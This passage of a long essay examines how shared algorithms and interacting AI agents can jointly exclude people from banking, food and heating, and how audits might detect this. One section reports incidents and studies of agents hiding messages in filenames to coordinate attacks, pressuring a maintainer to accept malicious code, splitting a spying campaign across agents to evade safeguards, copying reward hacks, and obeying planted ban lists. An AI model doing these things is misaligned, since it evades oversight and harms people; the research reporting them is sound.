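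In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues describe Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's 2022 argument that shutting someone out of a whole sector can be unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. They support it with the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get past. Even a well-justified test can be too severe if everything depends on it. Swedish bank accounts come close to being such a bottleneck, because a person without one may lose their login and have few ways to pay a bill.

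Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2022 that losing one job offer is usually not a serious harm, but losing all of them is, because it leaves a person unable to take part in society as an equal. Average error rates don't show this difference, as in the earlier example of five services that share a flag.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the most thorough reply. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on until the bottom ten are left without jobs. Ten people would also be left without jobs if every firm used a different ranking. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the rest, because the person that firm hired is no longer competing for the other jobs.

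Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that different algorithms give each person a better chance. If two firms each hire one of three candidates using the same random ranking, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, that candidate ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 combinations, which is also one third. They accept that an applicant might gain something from having a person read their application, but think the gain is usually small if the applicant doesn't get the job.

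Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture need not leave the same people jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm will respond to new skills and experience. They add that different algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. For example, if two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job.

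Their argument is convincing about how many people go without work, so the 4% of pymetrics applicants without a recommendation should not be counted as people who would otherwise have had jobs. It is less reassuring about which people go without. An algorithm can raise someone's score for a new qualification and still lower it because they graduated in 1995. Hedden and Raghavan say that monoculture could make a group's exclusion more or less likely, depending on the algorithms' biases. The results of Bone and colleagues suggest that many models may share a bias, at least for age, so using several of them might not help much.

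A shared ranking can benefit successful applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all the firms used the same model, because the best candidates received many offers and could choose among them. This result excludes the 30 applicants who got no job.

### Bank accounts are not like jobs

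The argument about jobs depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm accepted anyone above a fixed pass mark, fewer people would succeed under monoculture. They consider that scenario unrealistic for hiring because it assumes that using different algorithms would create more jobs.

For bank accounts, however, it is realistic to assume a pass mark, because a bank that opens an account for Karin doesn't have to turn away another customer. If three banks each refuse 10% of 100,000 people, independent decisions leave 100 people without any account, while identical decisions leave 10,000. Excluding those extra 9,900 people doesn't free up accounts for anyone else.

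| What a person applies for | Does one person's success leave less for others? | Do similar models leave more people with nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Yes | Not by much, but they can change who goes without |
| Rented flat | Yes | Not by much, but they can change who goes without |
| Loan | Partly | Possibly |
| Bank account | Hardly | Yes |
| Email or shopping account | Hardly | Yes |

Hedden and Raghavan group lending with hiring because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. That is reasonable in the short run, but a lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money, so loans probably fall between jobs and accounts.

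They consider film awards rather than bank or platform accounts, but the two are similar in that every jury can choose the same actor, just as every bank or platform can accept the same customer. They concede that monoculture would probably exclude more people from awards, but expect competition to reduce the effect, because viewers would lose interest in a ceremony that always repeated the last one. A bank could similarly profit by accepting good customers whom its competitors wrongly refuse. This works only if a customer is worth the risk of a fine, and banks may not think that customers abroad are.

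Platform accounts also fit the exception, but another platform is not always a substitute. For example, when Mark lost his Google account, he lost his family photos with it.

The strongest reason for banks to make similar decisions is that independent mistakes also help criminals. Suppose each of three banks wrongly accepts 20% of fraudsters. If the banks all use the same model, 20% of fraudsters get an account. If their decisions are independent, a fraudster who tries all three succeeds with probability

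1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. Adding chance to decisions, which some critics of monoculture favour, would create the same difficulty. Whether more varied decisions are worth it depends on how many honest people the banks refuse, how many fraudsters apply, and how much harm each mistake does.

Banks that all refuse the same customers also have trouble finding out whether they are right. If every bank refuses people with an address outside Europe, none will learn how many would have been good customers. Hedden and Raghavan consider this kind of problem perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people who shared all their information and always chose what looked best were more likely to settle on the worse of two options than people who learned in separate groups. An early run of bad luck could lead everyone to abandon the better option, and then nobody gathered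 the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

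## Could AI agents restrict a person together without being told to?

Banks with similar models can all refuse the same customer without communicating. AI agents can also exchange messages and look up more information. In Karin's week, the companies' systems affected one another only through links that somebody had built, such as the grocer's requirement for a phone login, but agents can form new links as they work. For example, an insurer's agent checking whether a house is occupied might request the date of the last delivery there from a grocer's agent, even though nobody at either company planned for this.

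Companies' agents are beginning to deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and that some agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them, and companies that share a platform can agree on rules. On the open internet, nobody governs the whole system, so the interaction between two agents can fail in a way that neither owner's controls can address. A household's bank, insurer, grocer and energy supplier rarely have a common owner, so usually no single company could fix a problem between their agents.

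### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A year earlier, Australia's Gradient Institute argued in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. In a group, much of what an agent reads and acts on comes from other agents, so testing it alone would not expose it to their mistakes. Agents may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. They can also produce a bad result together even when each pursues a reasonable goal.

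Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the term "network effects" for consequences that depend on how the parts of a system connect. In one experiment, they had an AI model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, for example for teenagers, and tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An account of why somebody missed a payment could lose its details in a similar way as agents summarise it for one another. We can't use these results to predict how fast a customer's record would degrade, because the model is now several years old and changing the style of a text encourages changes to its content.

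Small disadvantages can also add up for one person. Suppose five delivery services each have nine slots for the same ten customers. If each service drops its least profitable customer, one person may lose access to all five. Hammond and colleagues point out that systems designed to cooperate could cancel out such unfairness. In this example, each service would drop a different customer. But the services would have to share information about their customers to do this, and sharing information can also spread a mistaken flag from one service to the others.

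### A scenario with four agents

Owen is a fictional man who lives alone, and the four agents that help run his household are fictional too:

| Agent | Its target | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| His bank's budgeting agent | Keep him out of debt | Weekly spending limits |
| His energy supplier's heating agent | Stay within the heating limit | The thermostat |
| His grocer's agent | Avoid wasted deliveries | Orders and delivery slots |
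| His insurer's agent | Match the price to the risk | The home insurance premium |

Owen accepted the budgeting agent as a condition of his overdraft, so he can't raise its limits himself. He normally spends £110 a week on food (£65), heating (£35) and home insurance (£10).

1. In January, Owen's wages arrive a week late. The budgeting agent classes his income as irregular and limits the three bills to £80 a week for three months, with £45 for food, £25 for heating and £10 for insurance.
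2. The heating agent receives the new limit and lowers the temperature from 19°C to 14°C.
3. Owen spends several evenings at his sister's, where it is warm, and misses a delivery. The grocery agent treats the smaller order and the missed delivery as signs that he is away, and gives up his weekly slot.
4. The insurer's agent detects the cold house and asks the grocery agent about deliveries. It concludes that the house is probably empty, where a frozen pipe could burst unnoticed, and adds £10 a week to the premium.
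5. The budgeting agent takes the extra £10 out of the same £80, leaving £38 for food and £22 for heating. The heating agent lowers the temperature again, which the insurer's agent treats as further evidence that nobody lives there.

Each agent has met its target. Owen's wages have arrived by now, so he may have money in his account that he can't spend. After the first step, he can still have food delivered. After the third, he has to shop in person, and after the fifth, he can afford less food and less heat, although his income never fell.

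The loop depends on a mistake in the fourth step. Suppose that 2% of insured homes are empty, and that a cold house and missed deliveries are each ten times as common in empty homes as in occupied ones. If the insurer's agent treats the two signs as independent, the odds that Owen's house is empty are

(0.02 / 0.98) × 10 × 10 ≈ 2.04

which is a probability of about 67%. But both signs result from one spending limit. If they always occur together, the second adds nothing, and the odds are only

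(0.02 / 0.98) × 10 ≈ 0.20

or about 17%. An agent that knew about the spending limit would have little reason to go above the original 2%.

The heating agent could have prevented the mistake by giving the reason for the low temperature, but that would have told Owen's insurer that he was short of money. It would be better for the insurer's agent to ask Owen whether he was at home before raising the price. That would stop the loop, but he would still have £45 for food and £25 for heating until the bank reviewed the limit it had set because of one late payment.

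Under the three tests, Owen's situation is a hardship as long as he can get to a shop and stay with his sister. Otherwise it is domination, because the bank could restore most of his options by lifting the limit. It is domination without direction because the bank wants nothing from him.

### Would the group have a goal of its own?

It is useful to describe a termite colony as trying to build a mound, even though no single termite plans one. Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" when a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. They attribute a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group will do.

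To apply that test to Owen, suppose his sister pays £50 towards his heating. If the four agents together had the goal of confining him, we would expect them to cancel out her help, for instance by cutting his food budget. If each agent were pursuing only its own target, we would expect the house to warm up and the insurer's agent to have less reason to charge extra. The second outcome is more plausible, so the agents can trap Owen without a common goal. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called their discussion of it speculative.

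*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a later incident that came closer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during tests of their hacking skills. The agents used filenames as a hidden message board, shared ways to break in and called themselves a "swarm". One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

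That persistence looks more like a group goal than anything in Owen's house. But the agents were trying to get the answers to their tests, which each could have tried to do alone. Anderson thinks they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests.

In another incident, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pressed a real person who maintained a piece of open-source software to accept malicious code. It also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories. The pressure resembles coercion, but Anderson does not report that the maintainer lost access to any service.

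In Anderson's remaining case, a hacking group got past the safeguards by splitting a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents. This shows that agents can do harm together without any of them receiving an obviously harmful task, but the hackers had planned how the tasks would combine.

### How behaviour spreads between agents

The strongest experimental evidence concerns cheating on programming problems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any problem they could not complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

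Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated.

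Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

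If refusals spread like these cheats, one company's mistake about Owen could reach other companies and remain there after the first company corrected it. But the percentages may not apply to refusals. Agents that copied a cheat could pass a test that honest work could not pass, while a company whose agent copies a refusal can lose a good customer. On the other hand, the cheats broke an explicit rule and refusing a customer usually doesn't, so an agent would have less reason to avoid copying a refusal.

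Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents searching a shared library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. According to tbreak, a technology site, 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, but the group still used fake proofs to mark the last 34 problems as solved within 27 minutes.

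Agents can also coordinate by watching one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. Even without a way to send messages, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. This experiment shows the indirect coordination that Darius and colleagues had only inferred might happen. A customer in that market could not find a lower price by shopping around, although no agent had singled the customer out.

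Another Anthropic experiment produced the same kind of mistake as the insurer's. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Newer models often recovered, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

### When agents share judgements about a person

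*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question than those experiments, which involved no customers, because its agents dealt with real people. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and access to chat servers.

One researcher, Natalie, asked two of the agents separately to move a file. One refused and the other complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. The agent that had refused then warned the other that Natalie was trying to manipulate them, and the other stopped complying with her file requests. In effect, the agents now shared a flag on Natalie, although nobody had told them to exchange information about her. The warning was reasonable, since the researchers were there to test the agents'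 defences, but the agents could have treated an honest person the same way if that person's requests had looked suspicious.

In another case, false information led an agent to restrict people more directly. A researcher persuaded the agent to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added a list of "banned members" with invented reasons. When asked to enforce the list, the agent removed people from the chat server, including Natalie, without checking the list. The harm was small, and a person had given the order.

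These are individual cases from a study designed to find failures, so they cannot show how often agents behave this way. The agents also resisted many attacks, including more than 14 versions of a trick that used fake administrator commands.

### Losing options as a side effect

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured lost options directly, though only for simulated people. In their small grid worlds, an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues separate goals. They measure the bystander's control by how much the bystander's actions affect what happens three steps later. If four equally likely actions lead to four different outcomes, the measure is

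log₂ 4 = 2 bits

If the assistant behaves in such a way that all four actions lead to the same outcome, it is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The assistant reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on its abilities and training. Its training objective made a large difference even when its abilities were the same. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, those trained to help the user reach a particular goal reduced the bystander's control in 96% of the worlds, while those trained to keep the user's options open did so in 27%.

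The assistant sometimes harmed the bystander by failing to act. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by chance, so some of the measured loss is a failure to help.

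Training the assistant to value both people's control equally increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 worlds where the ordinary assistant had reduced it, but the user reached fewer goals as a result. A company would face the same trade-off if it asked its agent to protect people who were not its customers.

Yang and colleagues studied only one assistant at a time. The other experiments had many agents but did not measure a person's options. None of these experiments or incidents shows agents from separate companies jointly controlling someone, so Owen's week remains hypothetical, though there is some evidence for its individual parts.

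### An agent that works for the person

Owen could also have his own agent. It could tell the insurer that he still lived there, send the bank his payslip on the day his wages arrived, and look for another grocer. Some of the Swedes who lost their bank accounts had missed a deadline for answering the bank's questions. An agent could have answered those questions the same day.

Searching widely would help most if companies decided independently. Suppose ten grocers each have a 50% chance of refusing Owen. If he tries two, there is a 25% chance that both refuse. If his agent tries all ten, the chance that they all refuse falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on the same fraud score, that chance stays at 50%, and his agent would do better to get the score corrected.

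How early the agent objects may also matter. In one of Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent's warning, 20% of the others still cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already called it accepted. Refusals may not follow the same pattern, but the result is a reason to dispute a judgement before other agents have relied on it.

The companies' agents would also have to accept the evidence. In a discussion task run by Anthropic, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among the agents. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Owen's agent might hold the one fact that explains his cold house and fail to persuade the other agents.

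Proving who he was could be harder still. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher wrote to two agents claiming to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe this, but they checked by contacting the account that the researcher had said was stolen. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, including a photo. A real owner who had lost those accounts could not have convinced them. Karin, locked out of her phone login, could face the same problem even with an agent to speak for her.

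The people who most need such help may get the weakest agents. Hammond and colleagues warn of "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger agents out-negotiate those with weaker ones or none. An agent can often do better with more computing, but someone whose money is frozen can't pay for it. If Owen pays for his agent by card, he may lose it when the bank blocks the card.

Even good agents could obstruct one another. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million jobs and the system accepted 117. If every refused customer had an agent that appealed immediately and repeatedly, companies might respond by limiting appeals, and Owen's justified complaint would have to wait.

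## How could anyone detect the combined effect?

Owen's bank, insurer, grocer and energy supplier could each hire an auditor and pass. The bank's auditor would find that spending limits keep customers out of debt. The insurer's auditor would find that cold houses without deliveries are empty more often than other houses. Neither auditor would have reason to ask what happened to Owen, because no company's records contain the whole sequence of events.

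Stricter audits of each company would not solve this problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents that can do nothing forbidden alone may reach a forbidden result by combining their abilities. In the smallest case, each agent has one of two abilities that together unlock a third. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can correctly sort every pair into safe and unsafe. A regulator could approve only very limited agents, but would then reject some harmless pairs. These proofs do not show how often such combinations occur in practice, which can be measured only with data from several organisations.

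### Counting refusals person by person

Toups and colleagues arrange decisions in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker, and mark every failure with a 1. A company that audits itself adds up only its own column. To find people whom every decision-maker refuses, a researcher has to look for rows that contain only 1s, as the homogenization ratio does. Detecting Karin's problem would require columns from different sectors, including banking, groceries and energy.

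Official registers could supply some of this data. Every Swedish resident has a personal identity number, which lets researchers link records about the same person, as Bos and colleagues did. But registers mostly record what people obtained, not what they were refused. In an address register, someone rejected by ten landlords looks the same as someone who never wanted to move. Companies would have to report their refusals, and Sweden's largest banks may not even have recorded most of theirs. No published study appears to have linked refusals across sectors in this way.

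A panel of volunteers could write down refusals as they happen, but it would have to be large. Suppose one person in a thousand loses every important service in a given year. A panel of 2,000 people would contain two of them on average, and the chance that it contained none would be

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

or about 14%. If the volunteers report through a phone app, those two people are also the most likely to disappear from the data, because they may have lost their phone or login. It would be cheaper to recruit people whose bank has just closed their account and compare them for six months with similar customers who kept theirs. This would catch chains of refusals that begin at a bank but miss those that begin elsewhere.

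Volunteers can also collect evidence from the companies themselves. In Britain and the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to study Uber's pay in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. In early 2023, Uber began setting passengers' fares and drivers' pay separately in London. Drivers could not see the fare, so they could not work out Uber's share of a trip. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requested the data on behalf of drivers who volunteered. The combined records of 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips showed that after the change, Uber typically took a larger share, as much as 50% on some trips, and most of the drivers earned less per hour.

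That audit covered one company, but volunteers could send the same kind of request to their bank, insurer and phone company. Researchers could then put the answers on one timeline and see which refusal came first. Because volunteers differ from other customers, the results would be better evidence of how a chain of refusals works than of how many people it affects.

A German project described in AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* asked people to donate their records from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported that SCHUFA was still supplying several versions of its score. Some people scored worse under the first version of its bank score than under the second or third. Their chances of approval therefore depended partly on which version a bank requested, which an applicant could not have discovered from a single refusal.

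Companies do not always answer such requests fully. The privacy group noyb says SCHUFA left historical data out of its answers, which apparently affected 1.6 million people a year. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ten people each made four or five requests, and the researchers noted non-compliance and poor answers.

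The right of access may also become weaker. A European Commission proposal would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for requests that are not exclusively about data protection, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. A company might argue that requests made for an audit fall into this category. The proposal is part of a wider package that is not yet law. EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

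The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company may sometimes refuse even a person's first request for their data as abusive. datenschutz-notizen's *When access requests become abusive* describes the threshold for refusal as strict. The case concerned someone who subscribed to an optician's newsletter and asked for their data less than two weeks later. Karin would have a more obvious reason to ask, since the companies had already cut her off.

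### Complaints as an early warning

An ombudsman can notice that one group of people complains unusually often without seeing any company's internal data. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that compares two shares for each group:

overrepresentation = share of complaints / share of customers

The test updates this comparison after every complaint and raises an alarm when chance becomes an unlikely explanation. It also adjusts for the number of groups, because an ombudsman who monitors a hundred of them will see a few stand out by luck.

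Dai and colleagues tried the test on American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. When set to flag groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. If officials had been running it in 2021, it could have alerted them between late February and late March. In simulated complaints based on real mortgage decisions, the test also found groups that lenders had refused unusually often despite their healthy finances. Both trials used past data, so they don't show how well the test would work in a busy complaints office.

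A group may stand out partly because its members complain more readily. If a group has 1.75 times its expected share of complaints, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, its true rate of harm is at least

1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

times the average.

An energy ombudsman could detect compounding by checking whether people affected by a decision in another sector make a disproportionate share of complaints. In Sweden, banks closed the payment accounts of at most about 1% of the population in 2025. Suppose these people made 5% of the complaints about heating being cut off. Even if they were twice as likely as others to complain when this happened, they would lose their heating about 2.5 times as often as the average person. The ombudsman would need to add only one question to the complaint form, asking whether a bank had closed the person's account in the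 past year.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that complaints can uncover harms nobody thought to look for, but that somebody has to combine them before anyone can act on the pattern. As with bank closures, a small number of complaints would not prove that the problem is rare.

### Checking device rules by machine

Researchers have made more progress on a version of this problem in home automation. In one example from *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018), a smoke-alarm app opens a water valve to run the sprinklers during a fire, and a second app closes the valve when it detects a leak. Each app is sensible on its own, but together, the second app detects the sprinkler water as a leak and shuts off the sprinklers during the fire.

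The software, also called Soteria, looks for such conflicts before they happen. It reads each app's code and builds a model of the devices' possible states and the events that change those states. For example, a sensor that can be wet or dry and a valve that can be open or closed have four joint states. Soteria then merges the models of the apps in a home, and a program called a model checker searches for any sequence of steps leading to a state that breaks a rule, such as "the sprinklers run when there is a fire". If it finds one, it prints the steps.

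Celik and colleagues checked 65 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation system. Nine of the 30 apps that users had written and shared on a forum broke a rule on their own. The 35 official apps, which Samsung had vetted, all passed. But when the researchers examined 28 groups of apps that somebody might install together, three groups broke rules, and all three included official apps. In one group, a change of mode, such as from "home" to "away", could switch off the heater, smoke detector and security system.

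Some apps affect each other only through physical conditions in a room. One app might turn on a heater, and the rising temperature might cause another app to open the window, although neither app sends the other a message. *On the safety of IoT device physical interaction control* (2018) introduced IoTMon, a tool that finds such chains. Among 185 official SmartThings apps, it found 162 possible chains and rated 37 of them highly risky. Owen's insurer reacted to his heating agent in a similar way, by detecting that his house was cold.

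A third tool, IoTGuard, blocks dangerous combinations while the devices are running. In *IOTGUARD*, Celik, Tan and McDaniel added code to each app so that it must request permission before acting, and IoTGuard blocks any action that would break a rule. It stopped all 12 violations in a test with deliberately flawed apps. In a simulated home with 65 ordinary apps and automation rules, it blocked 16 unsafe or unwanted states. The checks made a single app about 17% slower.

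All three tools require someone to decide in advance what counts as dangerous. Soteria flagged one app for sounding a flood alarm when there was no water, but a user explained that the alarm told him when to water his Christmas tree. People also behave in ways that fixed tests do not cover, so *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses language models to imitate residents when testing ten smart-home rules.

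An analyst could apply the same method to Karin's week. Her bank account, phone login, grocery account and gas supply can each be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 states. The rule to check might be "a customer with money can always get food and heating". A model checker would find the sequence of steps from a flagged payment to a cold flat before it happened to a real customer. But it would miss the problem if the analyst assumed that everyone keeps cash at home and can walk to a shop.

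SmartThings apps were easy to check because they ran on one platform and the researchers could read their code. Banks keep their fraud rules secret, partly so that criminals cannot work around them, and a model trained on past fraud may contain no written rules to read. But the checker would only need to know what stops working after a bank freezes an account, not why the bank froze it, and the bank could disclose those effects without helping criminals much. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of check on the rules of banks, shops and energy suppliers together.

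### Measuring the options that remain

Instead of listing forbidden states, a researcher could measure how much a person is still able to do. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent senses later. In symbols, it is

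E = max I(A; S)

where A is the action, S is the later outcome, and I is the information that each carries about the other. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so E depends on what people could bring about, not on what they usually do.

When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, as in the earlier example of the bystander. Suppose Karin can reach eight different outcomes this week, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Her bank, grocer and energy supplier each remove a different two:

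| Companies restricting her | Outcomes left | Empowerment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Any one | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Any two | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| All three | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Each company alone causes her to lose 0.42 bits, so the losses measured in three separate audits would add up to about 1.25 bits. The actual loss is 2 bits, and the difference of 0.75 bits measures the compounding.

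This result depends on using a logarithm. If we simply count outcomes, she loses two to each company, and the combined loss of six is exactly the sum of the separate losses. With a logarithm, losing two outcomes out of four counts as worse than losing two out of eight, which is reasonable if people care about how much choice they have left. The figure of 1.25 bits would be the total loss if each company removed a quarter of the remaining outcomes, leaving her about 3.4 instead of two. If all three companies removed the same two outcomes, the total loss would be only 0.42 bits, because the second and third refusals would take away nothing new.

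A more serious objection is that counting options ignores how much each one matters. Karin would score well if she could choose among 500 ringtones but could not buy gas. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. In one arrangement, the person can flip seven switches unrelated to any goal, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. In the other, the person can reach whichever goal they choose, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first arrangement.

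One reply is to measure goals instead of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give, a person's power is

log₂ (C₁ᶻ + C₂ᶻ + ... + Cₙᶻ)

where each C is the chance that the person would reach one particular goal if they tried, and z is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. Take four goals, say food, heating, a phone call and paying the rent, and let z be 2. If Karin can count on all four, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each works only half the time, it is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as if she could count on one and had no chance of the others. The 500 ringtones add nothing unless somebody puts them on the list.

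The best argument for empowerment, the cruder measure, is that it requires no view about what Karin ought to want. An official who decides which goals count may leave out something that matters greatly to her. But a short list of needs like Olsaretti's seems better for detecting severe harm, because few people would dispute that food and heating belong on it. Counting all options could still be used to check for losses that the list omits.

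Researchers have tested these measures on simulated people, but not on bank customers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations. They looked at empowerment and a measure of how much outcomes reveal about a person's goal. The same situation scored highest on both only 58% of the time, even though the simulation left out distractions like the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show how a company could use its logs to estimate a minimum for the second measure, based on how often users get what they were trying to get and how often they would get it by chance. The company would have to know what each user was trying to do, and it can't always tell that from a log of failed payments.

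Measuring a person's power is also safer than telling an AI system to maximise it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that a system with that objective might manipulate people's beliefs or shift power from one person to another. A regulator who only measures power does not create an incentive to do either.

### A register of refusals could become a flag

A national register of refusals would be the simplest way to find people whom everyone refuses, but lenders and landlords would want to see it too. Someone with four refusals on it would look like a bad risk to a fifth company, even if one mistaken freeze had caused all four. The register would then be a shared flag that leads more companies to refuse the same person.

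Withholding the data from everyone would also block outside auditors, who already struggle to get it. *Access Denied* (2025) finds that their access mostly depends on terms set by the organisation they are auditing. A workable design has to let researchers count the people affected while preventing companies from using the data to look up individuals.

The Uber audit offers a small-scale model. Worker Info Exchange processed the drivers' files on a dedicated office laptop that only one senior staff member could use. Before the researchers received any data, the software removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a hash. The researchers could not trace a record back to a person, though the drivers and Worker Info Exchange still could.

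There are few enough possible Swedish identity numbers that a computer could hash them all and look for matches, so the organisation would have to add a secret key when hashing. Even then, the record itself might identify someone. A neighbour could easily recognise a person whose bank account closed on 3 March, whose gas went off on 6 March and who moved out in May. Researchers should therefore publish totals rather than individual histories.

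Sampling would reduce the danger further. If 0.2% of a population of 50 million lose every service, a random sample of 50,000 people would contain about 100 of them, give or take 20. That is precise enough to show whether the problem is growing. The file would be nearly useless to a lender who obtained it for screening, because it would cover only one in a thousand applicants. The researchers could also delete it after counting.

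Companies such as a bank and an energy supplier could use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to count the people they have both refused, without pooling names or learning who is on both lists. They would need a minimum list size, because a bank that submitted a list with only Karin's name on it would learn from a count of one that the energy supplier had cut her off too.

A count protects Karin's privacy but doesn't help her, because nobody knows whom to call. She could instead use data access requests to build and keep the combined record herself, and show it to an ombudsman when she needed help. Unlike a central register, this would create records only for people who wanted them. But a landlord with twenty applicants for one flat could ask to see hers, and Karin might find it hard to refuse.

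## Which safeguards prevent it, and at what cost?

A complete record of Karin's refusals would help her only if somebody had to act on it. Since 2023, Europe and the United States have adopted many rules that make refusals easier to challenge or harder to spread. Most of these break one kind of link between systems, and some also help the fraudsters banks are trying to stop.

### Limits on shared flags

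A shared flag does less harm if it expires. When a court in Germany releases a bankrupt person from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows this for six months, but the credit bureau SCHUFA used to keep its own copy for three years. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a private bureau may not keep the information longer than the public register does.

Deleting a bankruptcy flag early deprives lenders of a useful warning. Dobbie and colleagues found that an old bankruptcy is much less useful to employers, so it can make sense to show the flag only to lenders. That would preserve most of its value without letting it affect who gets a job.

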